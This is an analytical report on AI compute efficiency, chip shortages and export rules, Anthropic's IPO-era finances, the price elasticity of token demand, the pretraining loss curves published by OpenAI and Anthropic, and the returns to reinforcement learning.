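*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from standard formulas, which predict 2.5 million chip-hours for a model with V3's dimensions, close to the number DeepSeek reported. V3's low compute use is therefore consistent with ordinary scaling laws, which fits Amodei's argument that efficient methods don't make chips less important. DeepSeek's chief executive seems to agree. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that the company's problem was always the ban on advanced chips, not money.

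### What well-supplied laboratories did

Several of DeepSeek's efficiency methods came from companies with plenty of chips, which suggests that scarcity is not the main cause of efficiency. Its module for predicting extra tokens follows work by researchers at Meta, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although DeepSeek's engineers say nobody had used it for a large open model before. V4 also uses Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, where participants compete to train a model fastest.

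Anthropic appears to have reduced the compute that long contexts need as well. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. Epoch AI measured how long models take to begin an answer. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delays GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds when the prompt already has 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds when it has a million. For Claude Sonnet 5 the delay is 0.13 seconds at both lengths, which suggests that Anthropic has largely replaced ordinary attention, as the developers of Kimi K3 and the newer Qwen models have. OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction, since the part of the delay that grows with the square of the length is 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol. Response times are indirect evidence, because they also include network delays and queues.

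The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to* reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, costs $0.94 per task on a standard set of tests. Claude Opus 4.8, which early assessments rated about equal to it, costs $1.80, while OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol costs $1.04. Anthropic and OpenAI are both well supplied with compute, but in this comparison Anthropic looks less efficient than Moonshot while OpenAI looks at least as efficient.

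American companies also face scarce compute. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Yet customers renewing long rentals of the older Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that a shortage may lead AI companies to work harder on efficient serving. Expensive compute may therefore push every laboratory to use less of it, which makes it hard to find one without that pressure for comparison.

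### Moonshot and the rule of November 2026

Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued after the release of Kimi K3 that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate, citing Mooncake, software the company built because it lacked chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis agreed that talent and research had made up for much of the shortage, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

The size of China's compute shortage is uncertain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips crossed the border. Chips do cross it, and trade figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion worth being smuggled through Malaysia. DeepSeek judged V4 to be three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, but nobody can work out how much of DeepSeek's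 progress came from efficiency without knowing how much compute DeepSeek and its rivals used.

Scarce compute has hurt Chinese developers most visibly in serving models to users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how, in the summer of 2025, Moonshot's customers complained that Kimi K2 was extremely slow and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Both companies publish their models' parameters, so foreign providers with better chips can run the models for them, which relieves the shortage but doesn't make any model more efficient.

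Since November 19, 2026, a new American rule has required overseas data centres to have a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which has released a major model about every six months, expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027. The forecast comes from an unnamed person who knows the company's operations, and a company that opposes the rule has reason to stress the damage. Still, Moonshot evidently doesn't expect better methods to make up for the lost chips quickly enough to keep its six-month schedule.

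Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters. It released GLM-5.4 instead, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. This resembles induced innovation. Earlier shortages might have prompted the design, but the rule can't have, because GLM-5.4 came out within days of the rule taking effect.

American companies have made it harder to distil their models, which could cause the same delays. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation mostly affect the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on compute affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A delay to Kimi K4 would therefore be stronger evidence that compute limits were the cause than a delay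 to a minor update would be.

Chinese chips might replace some of the lost capacity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a competitive Kimi K4 on its usual schedule, the case that scarcity speeds up efficiency will be much stronger.

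## Company accounts and usage data: does efficiency reduce spending?

American developers have responded to the shortage of compute mainly by spending more on it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so the two companies are probably also taking a larger share of the supply.

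Total spending rose while methods became several times more efficient each year, so efficiency gains have not brought it down. They may still have slowed the rise, or caused part of it.

### Where Anthropic's compute goes

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus required to sell shares to the public in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus to estimate how the company divided its compute.

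| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14× |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |
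| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% | |

Anthropic brought in $1.14 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025, and $6.84 a year later. More efficient serving explains an unknown part of this sixfold gain. Anthropic also had better models to sell, and it had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted Claude. The chip shortage held down its serving costs and probably supported its prices.

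The compute bill still grew almost fourfold, because training, research and internal use rose from about half of the bill to two-thirds. Anthropic could have put its savings into better models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies do, or it could simply have raised more money for research.

The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which suggests that the cost of final runs has grown nearly as fast as Anthropic's total bill. But these runs are probably a small part of that bill. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That many operations would cost about $140 million on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour. Ten such runs would account for about a quarter of the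 $5.93 billion. Experiments, generating training data and the staff's own use of Claude probably make up most of the rest.

Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference in all of 2025. The sum, about $6.8 billion, is close to the $7.3 billion total in the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi compares the prospectus total with revenue of $4.6 billion that year.

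Anthropic's compute costs again grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, while compute and infrastructure costs rose by more than three-quarters, to $9.86 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The main reason was $5 billion of compute that the company had to rent at short notice. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes Anthropic as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it expects to rent more of this expensive capacity. Better methods were reducing the compute needed for each task, but Anthropic was paying more for each unit of compute on about half of its bill.

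### Why rising spending doesn't prove a rebound

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a classic Jevons paradox in which compute is getting cheaper but use is growing even faster, so total spending is rising. It puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for the year.

The paradox requires that the lower price itself cause the higher spending, which happens only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Suppose the price of a token falls tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.2, customers buy 10^1.2, or about 15.8, times as many tokens, and spending rises by 58%. With an elasticity of 0.8, they buy 6.3 times as many, and spending falls by 37%. Token use grows several-fold in both cases, so a surge in use could accompany either a rise or a fall in spending.

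Total spending is no better a test, because it also rises when models improve, when more companies hear about them, or when investors expect future demand. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports a Morningstar analyst's view that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. That may be correct, but if use is growing for reasons other than lower prices, it would hold at any price elasticity of demand.

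*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew almost fivefold during 2025, from $6.5 billion to $30 billion. The lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. If every customer's price had fallen that much and the elasticity were 1.2, lower prices would have raised spending only 1.7-fold. For lower prices to explain all of the growth, the elasticity would have to be about 1.6. It would have to be almost 4 if customers' prices instead fell 1.7-fold a year, as in Zhu's index of list prices.

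### How customers respond to price

Comparing a cheap model with an expensive one says little about elasticity, because the expensive one is usually better. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, noted that the right test needs price changes within a single model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found them among open-weight models, which several companies often serve at different prices. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models. For each provider, model and day, they fitted

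log(tokens) = β1 × log(price) + β2 × log(speed) + β3 × log(delay) + β4 × log(context length) + fixed effects

where speed is the number of tokens the provider generates per second, delay is the wait for the first token, and context length is the longest text it accepts. The fixed effects absorb anything that stays the same within a group, such as the quality of a model. The coefficient β1 is the elasticity, with a minus sign because use falls as the price rises. The last column applies each estimate to a tenfold price cut across the whole market.

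| What the fixed effects hold constant | β1 | Standard error | Change in spending after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 | 0.09 | −65% |
| The date and the model | −1.08 | 0.19 | +20% |
| Each model on each date, and each provider's lasting advantages with each model | −1.11 | 0.22 | +29% |

The first estimate is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate, but its standard error means the true value could be from about 0.7 to 1.5. A tenfold price cut would halve spending at the lower end and more than triple it at the upper end.

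Even a precise estimate of this kind would overstate how much the whole market responds to price. If one provider cuts its price by 10%, an elasticity of 1.11 means that it sells about 12% more tokens. Some or all of the extra sales may come from customers who switched from other companies serving the same model. If all of them do, total use hasn't changed, and the market's elasticity is zero. Demirer and colleagues therefore read an estimate barely above one as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run.

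OpenRouter's software may further exaggerate the response to price. Developers can let it choose the provider, and it tends to pick cheap ones, so part of the measured price sensitivity comes from the software rather than from developers' own decisions.

The long-run response could be much larger, because a company can't redesign its product within days of a price cut but may do so within a year. Demirer and colleagues accept that yearly price falls may raise use far more than daily ones, but their method can't measure this. Their sample is also unusual. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, and nearly half of their recent use was programming. The price estimates leave out chatbot subscriptions and closed models, whose prices hardly vary between providers. When a model becomes cheaper to run, a subscriber who pays $20 a month still pays $20, but may get a higher usage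 limit.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied the same marketplace in *State of AI* (2025), using records of more than 100 trillion tokens but with no access to the text. They compared use with the prices customers paid after discounts for stored context, and concluded that demand is fairly insensitive to price overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within models because it has the problem that Fradkin described.

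Other patterns also suggest that customers consider more than price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept 60 to 75% of the tokens for most of the period. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money. Customers seem to send a lot of simple work to cheap models and pay high prices for the rest.

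### Cheaper models or better ones

In 2025 many customers responded to falling prices by switching to better models. The average price of prompt tokens on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million all year, while the token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a common index. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of the Demirer study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which concluded that firms were buying better AI as well as cheaper AI. When the price per token stays constant, spending grows as fast as token use.

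New releases on OpenRouter suggest which improvements attract additional use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. It seems to have added to total use without taking it from other models, which looks like a response to price. But these comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, with no control group, and users may take months to find new uses for a better model.

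The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that price cuts didn't drive it. Its revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Zhu's index shows no fall in list prices between January and July. In the third quarter, OpenAI cut a price fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% that quarter. According to You and Bye, the surge may have begun when coding agents became good enough for serious work, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it to the launch of ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

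Some of the growth in 2026 could be a delayed response to earlier price cuts. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its Opus model in 2024 and charges $20 for Opus 5.5. The shortage of chips could also explain the slower growth in the third quarter, since a company with no spare capacity gains little from lowering its price. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. If that figure assumes unchanged use, as such estimates often do, it doesn't measure how many more tokens customers bought because of the cuts.

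Much of the growth came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. These customers already used Claude, so they must have found more work for it. Coding agents are an obvious possible reason, because one task can take many calls to the model.

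Better models and lower prices are partly linked as causes of higher spending, because efficiency can lead to both. If a developer uses its savings to build a better model and customers spend more to use it, efficiency has raised spending without any customer responding to a lower price. A price elasticity measured on existing models misses this effect, which may well be larger than the response to lower prices.

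### Rationing and advance orders

The chip shortage makes demand harder to measure. A specialist interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that AI companies currently prefer to limit each customer's use rather than raise prices, so usage depends on how many chips are available as well as on what customers want. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more if it had had more compute.

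If a provider is rationing access to a fixed number of chips and learns to produce twice as many tokens on each, it can sell the extra tokens to customers it had been turning away. In the short run, its chips stay just as busy and its compute bill stays the same. The rebound cancels the whole saving in compute, whatever the elasticity of demand would be without a shortage. The provider has to lower its price to find more customers only after it has served those who were waiting.

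Developers also buy most of their compute long before they use it. Anthropic links its higher revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of its 2026 bill therefore reflects the demand it expected in 2025, so comparing this year's spending with this year's efficiency gains misrepresents which came first. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware. No price cut explains an increase that large in six months, but a much higher demand forecast could.

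### The investment dispute of 2026

Sceptics mainly worry that the revenue these commitments depend on may never come. By November, Anthropic had promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, of which it expects to pay $447.5 billion before 2031. Those payments average about $105 billion a year, while its annualised revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover the money, and warns that demand for its coding products may be close to saturation.

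Efficiency makes this worry more serious in one respect, because older abilities lose their value so fast that a model doesn't earn money for long. According to the prospectus, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Research is therefore a recurring cost of staying in business, but the 85% margin excludes it. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research spending as a cost of revenue would lower the margin for the first half of 2026 to 55.5%, and counting all of it would lower the margin to about 26%.

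Investors had begun to share these doubts before the filing appeared. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that AI shares sold off worldwide in October because investors were uneasy about debt and slow returns, and that some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Higher borrowing costs and rising bond yields made investors even more cautious, and several companies postponed their listings because markets were unsettled.

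Falling share prices suggest that investors expect lower profits, which can shrink even while use of AI grows rapidly. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, AI may be extremely useful and still a poor investment. The International Monetary Fund fears a wider problem because the same companies invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. If AI earned less than these companies expect, their share prices would fall, their debts would become harder to repay, and they would not receive the revenue they had counted on.

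Those who defend the investment point to revenue. You and Bye put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, as more companies adopt them. Their total is rough, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

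Anthropic's slowdown also looks less alarming when annualized, because growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from the third-quarter level would take growth of only about 50 to 60% a year, although the $1.5 trillion valuation would require more. PitchBook also assumed that 40 to 50% of revenue would remain after serving costs, well below the share shown in the prospectus.

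Anthropic also seems unlikely to run out of money soon. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Of its $104 billion net loss over the same period, $94 billion came from accounting rules that count a rise in the company's own value as a loss on notes that investors can exchange for shares.

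The sceptics have a stronger case against OpenAI, whose planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 exceeds its annualised revenue of just over $40 billion in August. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to maintain that pace of spending.

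Anthropic's contracts limit how soon greater efficiency could reduce its spending. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. If new methods halved the compute it needed and customers bought no more tokens, its bill would barely fall at first. The weak demand would instead lead to idle chips, lower prices or lower margins. Anthropic's most flexible large contract is with SpaceXAI, for Nvidia chips that cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

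## Laboratories' own records: loss, compute and ability

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much all this spending had improved pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Then both companies published the pretraining losses of several generations of their models.

### OpenAI's losses

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Each loss was measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Pachocki chose loss on code because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining.

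GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-4o and o1 were at 0.904, and thezvi notes that even GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, at 0.876. After GPT-5.2 the loss fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.761 raises the probability a model typically gives the right token from 37% to 47%.

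Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki says automated research caused a small part of the acceleration, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, as groundbreaking mathematics did at about 0.76. OpenAI would take two and a half to four months to get from 0.732 to that range at the recent rate, compared with about a year and a half to more than two years at the old rate. thezvi doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the better mathematics, because everything about these models was improving at once.

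### Is the acceleration real?

According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, which could distort part of the curve. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for this code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to 0.96 on the new scale, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The change of tokenizer would then account for part of the flat stretch, unless OpenAI had already corrected for it. But it can't explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the switch.

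OpenAI also admits that the code sample is small, which makes each loss less certain. But an unusual sample would probably affect all the models similarly, so it is unlikely to have produced the bend.

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on December 4, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the main figures. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. Developers test on different text, so only the trends can be compared with OpenAI's, not the levels.

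机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, and its figures suggest that the pace roughly doubled. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, reaching 0.225 with an unreleased model in November. Using an unreleased model exaggerates the acceleration a little, since the earlier points are released models. Anthropic's pretraining may have sped up, but by far less than a factor of seven.

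### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. To show this problem, Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
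|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
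| Anthropic, unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in public configurations, so the scores are more comparable within each company than between them. Even among the newest Claude models, the rankings by loss and by score sometimes differ. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score.

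The gap also appears on the public index, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's scores on that index are 128 for the first GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. The uncertainty ranges of GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap.

The Rosetta Stone paper's return to compute can be used to convert these gaps roughly into training compute. In that paper, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both the paper's scale and the public index, and comparing them shows that 0.39 corresponds to 9 or 10 points on the index. By that measure, o3's 18-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to using 60 to 120 times as much pretraining compute. OpenAI gained almost a whole step in the GPT series, which used to take about 100 times more compute, with hardly any change in pretraining loss.

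Some of that gain came from longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With the same number of tokens, the newer model did only somewhat better. Most of its improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

Even without reinforcement learning, loss can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model has a lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose a model choosing between two tokens picks the right one 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.50. A second model picks the right token 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, because confident mistakes add heavily to the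 loss.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, as OpenAI's loss fell faster while its score rose more slowly. The score had risen by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. Over the next 19 months the score rose by 27 points and the loss fell by 0.14. 机器之心 reports that METR estimates the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up 4- to 10-fold, and that METR found no comparable acceleration in the index.

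METR's suggested explanation is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A benchmark score would then depend on both the base model and the gain from reasoning. If reasoning improved fastest in 2024 and 2025, and the base model improved fastest in 2026, the score could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

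The index may also be the misleading measure. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 149 to 176 may therefore represent more progress than the 27 points suggest. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best index score nearly doubled in 2024, as reasoning models arrived, and the post applies the same doubt to that acceleration.

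### What the scaling curve predicts

The pretraining scaling law can't produce OpenAI's curve if methods stay fixed and compute grows steadily. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, fourfold growth in compute removes about 22% of the reducible loss each year. A yearly fall of 0.022 would then imply a reducible loss of only 0.10 before 2026, while the later fall of 0.156 would imply 0.71. These can't both be right, because the irreducible loss is constant, so the reducible loss can't grow while the total loss falls.

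OpenAI increased its compute sharply for GPT-4.5, used less for GPT-5, and returned to very large runs for GPT-6, so the table below compares individual models. It shows how much effective compute, from more operations and better methods together, would have to increase to produce each fall in loss under the same exponent.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model |
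|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 7.8× | 1.9× |
| 0.6 | 1.9× | 21× | 3.1× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | about 400× | about 40× |

GPT-4.5 looks disappointing whichever floor is assumed. By this report's earlier estimates, it took roughly 6 to 27 times as many operations as GPT-4, but its loss fell only as much as a 1.4- to 2.7-fold increase should produce. The new tokenizer might explain part of the shortfall. With the 5% correction from the earlier example and a floor of 0.7, the drop in loss implies an 8.6-fold increase, which is within the estimated range. The exponent could also be wrong, because it comes from ordinary text, and code may follow a different curve.

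For the next step, the split between compute and better methods depends almost entirely on the floor. GPT-6 Astra took 1.4 to 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have taken a similar amount. If the floor is 0.5 or lower, the additional compute could explain the whole fall in loss. If it is 0.6, better methods must have contributed a gain of at least 2.6-fold, and if it is 0.7, about 50-fold. Nobody knows the floor, so we can't tell from the loss record alone how much of the recent progress came from efficiency.

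### How much compute the Claude models took

Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took much less. Kaplan concludes that recent gains in ability have come mostly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

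Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledged that it doesn't have their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could all have taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that the models below that threshold are mostly versions of Opus 4.

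Kaplan's conclusion could hold even so. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the figure Nesov uses as an example. That is about 14 times GPT-4's training compute, which would add 10 to 12 index points at the rate above, but Fable 5 scores about 44 points higher than GPT-4. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement would then have come from something other than a larger training run, such as better methods, better data or more tokens per answer. This estimate is rough because it applies a return to compute measured on Meta's Llama models to much more capable ones.

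Nesov also guesses that pretraining methods introduced in 2026 roughly tripled effective compute, which would let a developer match that hypothetical Fable 5 with 10^26 operations. Nesov suspects that both companies often continue training an existing base model instead of starting again. If so, several points on each loss curve may belong to the same model at different stages, which makes it harder to work out how much compute each improvement took than it would be for separate runs.

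### Returns to reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning produces large gains at equal loss, it matters how long those gains can continue. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. That estimate now has better support than the unnumbered o1 charts, because OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers, which confirms that each chart covers a hundredfold range.

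Another chart shows the score on a mathematics competition rising from about 26% to 88% across o1 and then o3, as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. That is about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase, half the gain from ten times more inference in the o1 chart. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 uses about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ord sees the same advantage in GPT-5 over o3, but this is weaker evidence because he doesn't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received and assumes another tenfold increase to fit the pattern.

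Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because the model learns little from each attempt. Pretraining gives the model a correct answer at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

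Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would match a whole step in the GPT series, which is a 100-fold increase in training compute. Earlier studies suggest that such an increase is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so it would take about a million times more compute. If training and inference compute are exchanged evenly, as Epoch AI assumes, it would take 10,000 times more. Either increase would be unaffordable for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

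The early gains took little compute because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. The next table shows the compute needed to increase reinforcement learning tenfold from different starting points, with pretraining compute set to 1. The last column shows how much inference is needed before the increase saves as much compute as it used, if it cuts the tokens needed for each answer to a third.

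| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Growth in total training compute | Inference needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09× | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.8× | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.5× | 14 |
| 10 | 9.2× | 135 |

A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one or two more jumps would end the period of cheap gains. A developer with very many users could still justify the third row, but few developers could justify the fourth.

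Progress has since continued in ways that Ord's estimates don't cover. OpenAI's loss began falling rapidly a few months after Ord wrote that pretraining had stalled. The estimates also describe what more compute achieves with roughly the same methods. Anthropic's scores kept rising while most of its models stayed below 10^26 operations in total, which leaves little room for enormous increases in compute for reinforcement learning. Better reinforcement learning methods, better base models or both must account for much of the improvement.

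Published experiments are still too limited to show where returns end. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of tasks a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

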